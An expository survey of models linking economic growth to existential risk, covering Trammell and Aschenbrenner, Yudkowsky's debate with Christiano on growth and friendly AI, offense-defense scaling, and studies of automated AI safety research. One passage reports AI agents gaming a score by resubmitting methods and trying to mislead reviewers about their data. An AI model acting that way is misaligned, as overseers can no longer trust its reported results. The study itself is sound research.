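Growth that slows too much can make catastrophe certain even under an ideal planner. If technology grows like $t^k$ instead of exponentially, the hazard rate falls like $t^{-k/5}$ with the simulation's parameters. Cumulative risk is then infinite if $k$ is 5 or less, which makes catastrophe certain eventually.

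The planner also changes the result for transition risk. Without policy, faster progress raises total transition risk when the exponent $\zeta$ from the five-experiments example is above 1. Once the planner is paying for safety, that limit rises to $1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 in the simulation. This higher limit assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Before the peak the limit is still 1, so anyone who thinks we are before the peak can't use the higher limit to defend faster progress today.

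### Earlier and later versions

Aschenbrenner wrote the first versions alone, in 2019 and 2020. In those, society chooses how to divide its workers and scientists between consumption goods and safety goods. The hazard rate rises with total consumption output to the power $\epsilon$ and falls with total safety output to the power $\beta$. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$, growth always lowers risk. If it is somewhat larger, risk follows a Kuznets curve. If it is much larger, catastrophe can be inevitable, because a bigger economy adds danger faster than any allocation of workers can remove it. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes an essay for general readers in which Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth leads people to place a higher value on life sooner, so society also moves resources to safety sooner.

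In July 2024 The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of working papers, released evaluations of the paper. Manheim, Bournakis and colleagues (2024) brought them together in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote a response. The December 2024 version of the paper, which is the source of the model and simulation above, drops the separate groups of workers and scientists. It has a single level of technology, which grows at a fixed rate, and a single policy choice, $x$. Technology itself now raises the hazard rate, whereas in the older model the danger came from producing consumption goods.

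The December 2025 version examines which growth rate would minimise risk. It mainly responds to earlier models in which stopping growth is perfectly safe. Once some dangerous technology exists, growth can reduce the danger both by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people willing to pay for safety. Faster growth therefore raises consumption and lowers risk up to the safest growth rate, beyond which higher consumption comes with more risk. This claim is more cautious than the one in the 2024 abstract, which said that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or if acceleration itself is dangerous.

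### Whether people really pay more for safety as they get richer

The model needs a planner whose concern for survival grows faster than income. Most of the evidence on whether real people are like that is about ordinary dangers, such as illness, risky jobs and pollution, rather than existential risk.

At first sight, health spending is the most encouraging evidence. Americans spent about 5 percent of gross domestic product on health in 1960 and spend about 18 percent now. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that this increase is a rational response to growth. A rich person gains little from a third car but a lot from an extra year in which to enjoy everything else, so people should spend a larger share of their income on living longer as they get richer. Hall and Jones's model closely resembles the one above and also uses curvature above 1.

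But health spending may have grown for other reasons, such as new treatments, wider insurance and rising prices. In a 2013 paper, Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo tested the role of income using parts of the southern United States where incomes rose and fell with the price of oil. They estimated that a 1 percent rise in income raises health spending by about 0.7 percent, and they could rule out anything much above 1.1 percent. At 0.7 percent, the share of income spent on health would fall as incomes grew. Their method captures local and fairly short-run effects, so it may miss slow changes in what people across a whole country want, but the result weakens the case that rising incomes explain the trend.

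The value of a statistical life is a more direct test. Economists infer it from choices about small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay \$1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay \$10 million to prevent one expected death. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the starting level of technology in their simulation so that a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption today, close to an estimate of about five for the United States in 2019. With that ratio and $\gamma=1.5$, their utility function implies that a 1 percent rise in income increases the value of life by about 1.75 percent. If $\gamma$ were 1, the increase would be 1.25 percent. A smaller increase would suggest a world in which the planner never makes humanity safe.

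The estimates fall on both sides of that line. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman reported in 2017 that the value of life rises by 0.5 to 0.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in income within the United States, and by slightly more than 1 percent across other countries. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who followed American wages for dangerous jobs from 1940 to 1980, found 1.5 to 1.7 percent. The historical estimate is probably more relevant, because the question is how a whole society's priorities change as it grows richer, and comparisons between people at one moment pick up temporary differences in income. But it covers only one country over four decades.

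Estimates of curvature from other kinds of behaviour don't settle the question either. In 2006 Raj Chetty, one of the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite for values above 1, estimated it from people's decisions about working hours and got an average of about 1. The exact value matters because, with the other parameters unchanged, the long-run hazard rate takes about 100 years to halve at $\gamma=2$, about 170 at 1.5, and more than 700 at 1.1. So someone who is confident that $\gamma$ is only slightly above 1 should expect a positive but poor chance of survival.

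The environmental Kuznets curve is the closest analogy, and Nancy Stokey's 1998 model of it is a forerunner of the hazard function above. In the early 1990s, Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that several kinds of urban air pollution rise with national income up to a point and then fall. Ten years later, William Harbaugh, Arik Levinson and David Wilson repeated the analysis for sulphur dioxide and other pollutants with corrected and additional data. They found that the shape of the curve, and whether it peaked at all, depended on which cities, years and control variables they included.

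The pattern is clearest where the people who pay to clean up pollution also breathe the cleaner air. Sulphur dioxide does much of its harm within a few hundred miles of its source, and rich countries have cut it sharply. Carbon dioxide harms people everywhere, wherever it is emitted. Emissions have fallen in a number of rich countries, but global emissions have kept rising as the world has grown richer. Protection against an engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter would also benefit people everywhere, so carbon dioxide seems a better guide to existential risk than sulphur dioxide, and it gives less support to the model.

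Current government spending on existential safety is weak evidence on whether richer societies buy more safety. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about \$100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, roughly one or two dollars for every million dollars of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that mainly address smaller disasters. They also note that nobody spent anything 300 years ago, since hardly anyone had thought that humanity could destroy itself. Spending has since grown as a share of income, as the theory predicts, but almost any theory would predict growth from zero.

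### Many governments instead of one planner

A single planner who pays for a safety measure gets all of the benefit, but a country that pays for one shares the benefit with the whole world and may also fall behind its rivals. In the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* discussion, some readers of the 2019 draft found Carl Shulman's criticisms of it persuasive, and one commenter worried that competition between nation-states could change the results. Trammell himself suggested an extension that would compare the benefits of faster growth with those of better international coordination.

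Suppose every government in the model acts like the planner but counts only a tenth of the benefit of its safety measures, because the other nine-tenths goes to foreigners. With the simulation's other parameters unchanged, safety spending then begins about 80 years later, the hazard rate peaks at around 0.9 percent a year instead of 0.18 percent, and the chance of survival falls from 65 percent to about 10 percent.

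Faster growth still lowers cumulative risk in this version. Governments neglect safety, but less so as they grow richer, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4 percent a year in the long run. This is the best reply to the objection, but it covers only free-riding, not racing. If a dangerous technology gives its owner a military or commercial advantage, a richer government can afford more safety but may also buy more of the technology. In that case, growth doesn't reliably lower $x$, and the model doesn't predict what happens instead.

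On these numbers, better coordination looks far more valuable than faster growth. Moving from a tenth of the benefit to all of it raises the chance of survival by about 55 percentage points, while a ten-year leap in technology raises it by less than one.

### Exponents that nobody has measured

The planner can make the world safe only if $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, and there is very little evidence on the value of either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate $\beta$ once, using a 2024 chapter by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Shulman and Thornley think that \$400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. Spending about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption would therefore cut the risk by at least about 5 percent, which implies that $\beta$ is at least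 87.

This figure helps show that the first safety measures are very effective, but it cannot hold for large sacrifices, and it gives no information about $\alpha$. The exponents may also change as technology does. If today's safety tools are weak compared with later ones, projecting both of today's exponents forward would wrongly suggest that humanity is doomed. The projection could instead be too optimistic if the next dangerous technology is much harder to guard against than the last. People can also switch to products that rely on safer technology, which would lower $\alpha$ without anyone consuming less.

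Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly address this by proving more general results. They keep $\gamma$ above 1 but replace the formula for the hazard rate with much weaker conditions, mainly that the hazard rate responds at least as strongly to $x$ as to technology. Under those conditions, accelerating technology makes survival more likely whenever survival is possible. For some hazard functions, the planner eventually stops consumption from growing even though technology continues to advance. Anyone who cites the paper against strict regulation has misread it, since growth lowers risk in the model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

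### The time of perils

The Kuznets curve also matters to a dispute about how much the present generation can affect the far future. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, and the gain would be one century whatever the constant risk was. Reducing risk today has enormous long-run value only if risk later becomes very low, which is why the time of perils hypothesis matters so much to longtermists.

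Thorstad rejects the Kuznets argument for the hypothesis, though he considers it the best available, according to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*. In the 2020 model, consumption causes the risk, but he thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from growth in technology. If they do, rich people's willingness to consume less gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

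Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that he was criticising an earlier draft, and that the current model is robust to the criticism. The reply partly succeeds, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly and risk still falls, so the argument no longer depends on consumption being the cause. But the planner must still be able to reduce risk by giving up consumption. This is plausible for a hazardous factory, which a government can close. It is less plausible for knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious, which stays available after people stop using it. A commenter who explained the 2019 draft in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* discussion made a similar point. In that draft, ideas are harmless until people act on them, but the commenter thought that once somebody knows how to build a certain kind of AI, the damage might be done whether there are a hundred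 copies or one.

Commenters in the same discussion noted that the simulated decline in risk takes centuries. If a decisive event such as the arrival of very powerful AI happens within the next several decades, it will come while risk is still rising and safety spending is still low. One reply was that a richer society might handle the event more carefully, and that safety depends on how much effort people put into it, not on how many years pass. This may be true, but in the simulation the planner puts no effort into safety until around 2049, so the model doesn't support this reply if the event comes before then.

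### How bad policy has to be

Real governments do not behave like the planner. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if they care only about the present generation. In the simulation, the planner waits because a dollar spent on safety today would return a little under 50 cents' worth of benefit. If the first dollars are as effective as Shulman and Thornley believe, they are about 40 times more effective than the simulation assumes. Each would then return around $20 of benefit, and the planner would spend heavily on safety now.

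Neglect on this scale makes survival much less likely, but it doesn't by itself mean that slower growth would be safer. Governments that always undervalue safety by the same factor still buy more of it as they get richer, so growth still helps. If governments never buy any safety, the hazard rate rises forever and catastrophe is certain at any growth rate, although slower growth would delay it. For slower growth to be safer, Trammell and Aschenbrenner require the policy failure to be "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of reaching a safety-conscious future sooner. They give no general measure of this, but the counterexample in which protection improves only with time shows that slower growth can be safer.

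Delay is a more realistic failure. Suppose governments always choose the level of safety that would have been right $L$ years earlier, when technology was smaller by a factor of $e^{gL}$. With $\alpha=1$, the hazard rate is then higher by that factor, both at its peak and during the decline that follows. But faster growth also shortens each stage, whose length is proportional to $1/g$. If we ignore changes in the value of the future, cumulative risk is roughly proportional to $e^{gL}/g$, which is smallest when $g=1/L$.

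| Delay in policy | Height of the peak at 2% growth, compared with no delay | Safest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 times | 10% |
| 25 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 50 years | 2.7 times | 2% |
| 100 years | 7.4 times | 1% |

If technology grew by 2 percent a year, slowing down would reduce total risk only if policy ran more than about fifty years late. At 10 percent a year, a policy delay of more than ten years would be enough.

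Past delays have been both shorter and longer than fifty years. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but the United States only began to reduce it in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996, about seventy years after the warnings. Growing faster than today would make the world safer if governments respond to existential risks as quickly as they did to ozone depletion, but growth is already too fast if they respond as slowly as they did to lead.

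## Whether extra effort helps dangerous work more than protective work

Spending on safety protects society only if researchers can turn the money into safeguards. The models discussed so far assume a rate at which they do this. A broad gain adds people, money and computers to many kinds of research, but the extra effort speeds up some projects more than others. If it speeds up dangerous projects more than work on their safeguards, general progress can bring the danger before the protection, even when every budget grows by the same proportion.

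### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument about AI in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). "FAI" means friendly AI, a system that is more capable than people and has goals that are good for humanity. Yudkowsky thought that economic growth would be good if the future brought only steady technological progress. But he expected the long-run outcome to depend on whether friendly AI came before unfriendly AI, whose goals are not good for humanity.

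He thought people could build an unfriendly AI by cobbling together separate pieces, so many teams could work on it at once. A friendly AI would need a theory of how a system can keep its goals while redesigning itself. Each insight in such a theory depends on earlier ones, so adding teams doesn't help much. He also thought raw computing power would help more with unfriendly AI. A richer world has more AI researchers and computers, which should speed up work on unfriendly AI more than work on the theory. He said he would rather have 2055 than 2035 as the default date for unfriendly AI.

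Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to speed up the world economy, and he felt inhibited about publishing his own ideas for doing so. He did not suggest that anyone should try to slow the economy, which he thought would have very small effects and carry many risks. To frame the question, he asked in the comments whether humanity would be better or worse prepared for AI if the progress made from 1913 to 2013 had taken ten years less, so that the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003.

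### A worked reversal

We can make the argument exact with a function that economists often use for research. Suppose $R$ researchers produce $cR^\lambda$ units of progress a year, where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. A project that needs $X$ units then takes

$$T=\frac{X}{cR^{\lambda}}$$

years. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers finish in half the time. If $\lambda$ is 0, extra researchers make no difference. Values in between are normal, because people duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results.

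Suppose a dangerous project is due in 20 years and has $\lambda=0.9$, while its safeguard is due in 18 years and has $\lambda=0.5$. Growth then multiplies the number of researchers on both by the same factor.

| Researchers on each project | Danger arrives in | Safeguard arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 20.0 years | 18.0 years |
| 1.3 times | 15.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 2 times | 10.7 years | 12.7 years |
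| 4 times | 5.7 years | 9.0 years |

Without the extra researchers, the safeguard is ready two years before the dangerous technology. With twice as many researchers, both projects finish sooner, but the dangerous technology arrives two years before the safeguard. The order reverses once the number of researchers rises by about 30 percent.

Doubling the number of researchers divides the first waiting time by $2^{0.9}$, or about 1.87, and the second by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41. A uniform speed-up would divide both by the same number, so it could never reverse their order.

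Extra researchers can still reduce risk when the safeguard is much further away than the danger. Suppose an engineered virus is due in year 11 and its countermeasure in year 22, with the same values of $\lambda$ as before. Doubling the researchers brings the virus forward to year 5.9 and the countermeasure to year 15.6. The wait for the countermeasure shortens by a smaller proportion but by more years, so the period of exposure shrinks from 11 years to 9.7. For a small increase in researchers, the exposure shrinks if $\lambda T$ is larger for the safeguard than for the danger. With these values, the safeguard must be more than 1.8 times as far away as the danger. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest when the safeguard would otherwise arrive first, or not long after the danger.

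He may have meant something more extreme than a low value of $\lambda$. Under the formula, a large enough crowd could finish any project in a week, but some chains of reasoning may have a minimum length. Suppose that 9 of the safeguard's 18 years consist of steps that extra researchers can't speed up, compared with only 2 of the dangerous project's 20. With ten times as many researchers on each, the dangerous project would finish in 3.8 years and the safeguard in 9.9.

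### The odds and the replies

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the argument needs five claims to all be true. The future must depend mainly on whether AI is friendly. This must happen fairly soon, with relevant work already under way. Success must depend on having a theory of stable goals. The main difficulty in developing that theory must be the long chain of insights it requires. Finally, growth this year must noticeably change how many people work on AI at once. He gave each claim at most a 50 percent chance, and all five together less than 1 percent.

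He guessed that even if they were all true, one extra year of 1 percent higher productivity would make the future only about 0.002 percent worse. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance gives 0.00002 percent. He thought the benefit of growth in reducing the risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

Yudkowsky gave much higher odds:

- 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 that the future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI.
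- 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1 that friendly AI has insight-heavy problems that divide among workers less well than unfriendly AI does.
- 10 to 1 or better that growth affects AI work, since a wealthier planet will have more AI researchers.

Multiplying these together as if they were independent gives a probability of roughly 50 to 66 percent. He dropped the claim about timing because even an 80-year wait would not have made him confident that there was enough time. He also complained that anyone can make a claim look improbable by dividing it into enough parts and leaving out the other ways it could be true.

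He considered the claim about dividing the work the weakest of the three. He also hoped that growth might have enough good side effects to outweigh the harm, although he wanted to see at least one plausible example. The debate led him to question his conclusion, but not to give it up.

Christiano's objection about size seems stronger than his objection about probability. He imagined a million extra knowledge workers arriving for one year and then leaving. This would hardly affect the race between safe and unsafe AI unless much of the relevant work happened in that year, and little of it was happening in 2013. The objection is weaker now that companies are building powerful AI systems, because a larger share of any extra effort goes into that work.

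Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth should have the opposite effect. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do, in sequence, work that once took several, without a newcomer having to learn everything from scratch. Driverless cars, for example, give a researcher more hours to think. On this view, growth is like slowing down time, which should help most with problems that depend on long chains of insight.

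By the formula, Grace is right if growth makes each researcher more productive without adding researchers. If each researcher's yearly output doubles, for example, the danger arrives in 10 years and the safeguard in 9, so the safeguard stays ahead. The order reverses only if growth brings more researchers. Real growth does both, because a richer country gives its scientists better tools and employs more of them. Grace acknowledged that growth might speed up many activities without speeding up thought, but she considered that a separate argument that somebody would have to make.

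Christiano's case for growth is that it speeds up whatever people are trying to do. It does not speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than deliberate work. A faster-growing world therefore goes through fewer wars before reaching any given technology. When Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example involving AI, Christiano suggested that better education and public debate might lead somebody to delay running an unsafe system. Yudkowsky replied that faster growth would also force that decision sooner, with less time beforehand for careful thought.

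Christiano and Yudkowsky both discussed processes that take a certain number of years however fast the economy grows. Christiano had in mind the harmful ones, such as wars, which are a reason to grow faster, and Yudkowsky the useful ones, such as deep theoretical work, which are a reason to grow more slowly. Neither could say which matter more.

Other commenters doubted that $\lambda$ is fixed. One pointed out that semiconductor research is so well funded that it has probably used up most of the gains from adding people, whereas research on friendly AI had hardly begun. Another noted that institutions such as peer review let many people share work that would otherwise happen in sequence. Wei Dai suggested that the scarce resource might be good philosophers, who are far fewer than the technical people humanity could recruit. He thought that giving an AI the right values was more a philosophical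 problem than a technical one.

### When attack and defence grow together

Extra effort can also change the balance of risk when both sides use it equally well. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study what happens when investment in attack and defence grows by the same proportion. They argue that the ratio of attacker to defender spending needed for a successful attack can change with the amount spent. Earlier writers often treated this ratio as fixed, so that if an attacker needs \$3 million to beat a defender who spends \$1 million, \$6 million should beat \$2 million.

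Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless, because an invader can walk around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts on its eastern frontier, did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both countries had spent twice as much, France would plausibly have fared better.

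Their model of an invasion has a front with $N$ points. The defender does not know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its force $D$ evenly. The attacker concentrates its force $A$ on a few points, up to a maximum useful concentration $M$ at each, and must outnumber the defenders there by a ratio $B$ to break through. In their example, $N$ is 10, $B$ is 2 and $M$ is 1. If each side has a force of 2, the attacker sends 1 unit to each of two points, against 0.2 units of defenders. It loses 0.4 at each point and gets 0.6 through, or 1.2 in total. If each side has a force of 5, the defender has 0.5 at every point, and the attacker loses everything it sends.

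Their second model covers *zero days*, software flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. A system has $N$ flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The expected number of zero days is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed:

$$\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the two models give these results.

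| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When attacker and defender increase their investment equally, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. At low levels of investment, each increase gives the attacker more gaps to exploit, but at high levels the defender has covered nearly everything. The Allied landings in Normandy fall between these two stages. The Allies hid where they would land, which made Germany spread its troops over many beaches, but Sword Beach was already so crowded that more Allied soldiers would have been of limited use there. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible landing site more comfortably.

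Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe, enough investment must let the defender fully cover every point, some lower level of investment must leave gaps, and an attack that fails at every point must fail overall. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way and adding more cannot form a solid wall. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and stops 80 percent, 2 of 10 missiles get through, or 20 of 100, so equal growth keeps helping the attacker. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and each destroy several attackers, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

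Broad gains support both dangerous and protective work, because wealth raises budgets and better technology makes each dollar go further. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of automated tools for finding software flaws. In their model, these tools help attackers until they can find most flaws, and find them faster than programmers introduce new ones. But if attackers and defenders use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps defenders from the start.

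This pattern is less reassuring for existential risk, because it describes the expected number of successful attacks and a catastrophe may need only one. Suppose each side finds 8 of the 10 flaws. The expected number of zero days has fallen from its peak of 2.5 to 1.6, but the chance that the attacker has at least one is still 98 percent. At 9 flaws each it is 90 percent, and it reaches zero only when the defender finds all 10. If one gap is enough, defence has to be almost complete before more investment helps much. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so it remains unclear whether equal growth in biotechnology eventually favours defence.

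### What AI researchers do for safety

AI systems have started to supply research labour, and the way they add it affects whether dangerous or protective work benefits more. A company can run a system faster, which is like Grace's more productive researcher, or run more copies, which is like adding researchers. Suppose research labour on both projects in the worked example rises a hundredfold. If the increase comes entirely from speed, the danger arrives in 2.4 months and the safeguard in 2.2 months. If it comes entirely from copies, the danger arrives in just under four months and the safeguard in nearly two years.

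In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI systems do protective research. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with harmful requests. Chen and Kirchner were working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

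For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results on a forum. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that the method closed. It was averaged over three to five tests so that failing to improve on any one gave zero. A separate check disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

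The agents improved all ten behaviours. In every case, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had 2.5 years of experience on average and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about \$4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid \$150 an hour. A team of five agents therefore cost about \$130 to run, excluding the chips for training, before it beat the best of several human ideas that cost up to \$1,200 each.

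This comparison favours the agents. They could try a method, see the score and improve it, while the humans submitted an idea and never learned how it scored. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were probably lucky. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The experiment is stronger evidence that AI labour is cheap and useful for this kind of work than that it outperforms human researchers.

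The agents got similar results in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not. If experienced people don't need to direct each project, they are less of a bottleneck, and a company can add many more agents.

Many agents may still duplicate each other's work. Of the methods they proposed for reducing flattery, 98 percent used the same basic approach, and for power-seeking the figure was 95 percent. Such crowding makes $\lambda$ less than 1. Scores kept rising anyway, and when the researchers removed the shared forum in a single trial, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap instead of 23 percent. Estimating $\lambda$ directly would require runs that differ only in the number of agents, and a matching experiment on capability research for comparison.

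Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what an AI company would do. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set raised the early version's score on a safety audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the audit covered only the ten behaviours Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not apply to overall safety.

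These results are evidence against the 2013 view that safety research depends almost entirely on a chain of deep insights. Much of today's safety research consists of many experiments that an AI company can run in parallel. But the agents succeeded on problems where results can be scored quickly and reliably, and the main dispute is about problems where scoring is slow and unreliable.

Slow feedback is one difficulty for safety research. Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only when a system works on a task for days. The five agents made about 150 attempts in two days, or 30 each. If each attempt took a week, the same search would last about seven months. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Adding agents helps only if they can learn something before the previous round of experiments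 ends.

Protective work can also be hard to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving consider using each generation of AI to make the next one safe. Even if the AI does not sabotage the work, they argue, safety research involves vague questions on which people cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Humans and AI systems could miss the same errors, leading a company to release a dangerous system it believed was safe.

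In the formula, such errors make measured progress on the safeguard higher than real progress. Faster research can then make things worse, because people who wrongly believe they have a safeguard will go ahead when they might have waited if they knew they had none. This is less of a problem for dangerous projects. People can usually tell that a more capable system works because it does something useful, and a company that overestimates its system's capability will notice when customers complain.

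Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, they tried to mislead the reviewer about what their data contained. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and a system that pursued a high score more aggressively might cheat more successfully.

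### How productive safety research has to be

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines what happens if AI speeds up capability research but not safety research. He models the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly every intellectual task, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, computing power grows eightfold in that time. Because quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of capability research, this growth makes the research about 2.8 times as fast. The AI's own contribution multiplies that speed by ten, for a total speedup of about 28 times.

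Safety research does not speed up in his main scenario. A laboratory that devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month, from the first month to the last. This constant rate is an assumption, and it is the modern version of Yudkowsky's claim that AI progress benefits more from brute force than safety research does. If the laboratory moves all its computing power to safety, safety research gets 20 times as much but goes only 2.74 times as fast. The same increase would make capability research 4.5 times as fast.

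Like *Agreements Have a Clock*, the scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan takes this figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance at about 40 percent under a strict safety regime. He represents that regime as a year's pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the chance to about 40 percent. The resulting rate also matches the earlier paper's, but this is not independent evidence. Gan says that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

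He therefore asks how productive the research would have to be. Suppose a government promises to keep the monthly hazard below about 5 percent and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival doesn't catch up. Without safety research, the final system would have 57 times the permitted hazard. An amount $S$ of safety knowledge multiplies the hazard by $e^{-S}$, so the laboratory needs $S=\ln 57$, or about 4.05. At the fastest rate in the scenario, 0.236 a month, this takes 17.2 months.

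The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12-month delay. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times ($17.2/30$) as productive as Gan assumes. This is a minimum because it leaves no computing power for developing the AI.

Gan also finds a plan that works at 0.69 times the assumed productivity. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its AI along the original path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development uses one-eighth of that power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not determine whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

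The plan does worse if people learn little about strong AI systems from safety research on weak ones. In a version of the scenario where half of safety knowledge becomes useless as AI advances over the period, the plan needs higher productivity than was assumed. If stronger systems also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning of the period to about month nine. This supports using better AI to do the safety work, but only if the research improves before the AI becomes too dangerous to keep running.

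Slowing AI down can also increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research from 50 percent of computing power to about 8 percent. If safety research is useless, the added state risk under this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The case for slowing AI down so that safety research can catch up therefore needs some evidence that safety research works, as well as evidence that capability research is moving faster.

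## Whether faster science is worth its risks

Comparing dangers only with safeguards leaves out most of what science does, such as curing diseases and raising incomes. Those gains might justify a little extra danger. Clancy, who ran the innovation policy grants of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, measures the benefits and the dangers in the same unit. In the first version of his paper, he put the return to science at about 220 times his benchmark. He lowered this to between 60 and 70 times in the second version, from May 2024, which is the source of the figures below.

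### A year of science and a year of delay

Clancy defines the value of a year of science by imagining that all science stops for one year and then carries on as before. The value is the difference this pause makes to total human welfare. He assumes that speeding science up by the equivalent of a year would do about as much good as the pause does harm.

The benefits of science arrive late. Studies of research budgets, and of the scientific papers that patents cite, suggest that a discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology in a leading economy. The technology takes longer to reach the average person. World income per head is about 60 years behind that of the leading scientific countries, and life expectancy is about 48 years behind. Clancy takes the midpoint, 54 years, and adds it to the first 20, so science done this year starts to help the average person after 74 years. From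 then on, losing a year of science leaves everyone's income 0.25 percent lower than it would have been and sets health back by about seven months.

The danger arrives sooner, around 2038 in Clancy's main scenario, when small groups become able to engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones. Everybody's yearly chance of dying then rises by a fixed amount, $d$. A year without science postpones this by a year. A pandemic that starts in one rich country reaches the rest of the world within months rather than decades. Clancy calls the period of higher risk the time of perils, but in his main model it has no natural end.

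He also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide, most likely because of transformative AI. This assumption makes delay valuable, because the change might come before the danger does. It also shrinks the benefits, because present trends have a 74 percent chance of lasting until the danger begins but only a 22 percent chance of lasting until the benefits do.

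A simplified case shows how the sum works. Suppose a child is born in the year the danger begins, and a parent can postpone the danger by a year by stopping science. The extra year of danger gives the child a chance $d$ of dying, and that death would also rule out a grandchild. If each life is worth $U$, carrying on with science costs $2dU$. The benefit goes to the grandchild, whose life becomes about 0.125 percent better through higher income and 0.261 percent better through longer life. Costs and benefits are equal when

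$$2d=0.00125+0.00261$$

so $d$ is about 0.19 percent a year. Counting great-grandchildren raises the break-even point to about 0.26 percent, because the extra year of danger comes only once while the gains from knowledge continue.

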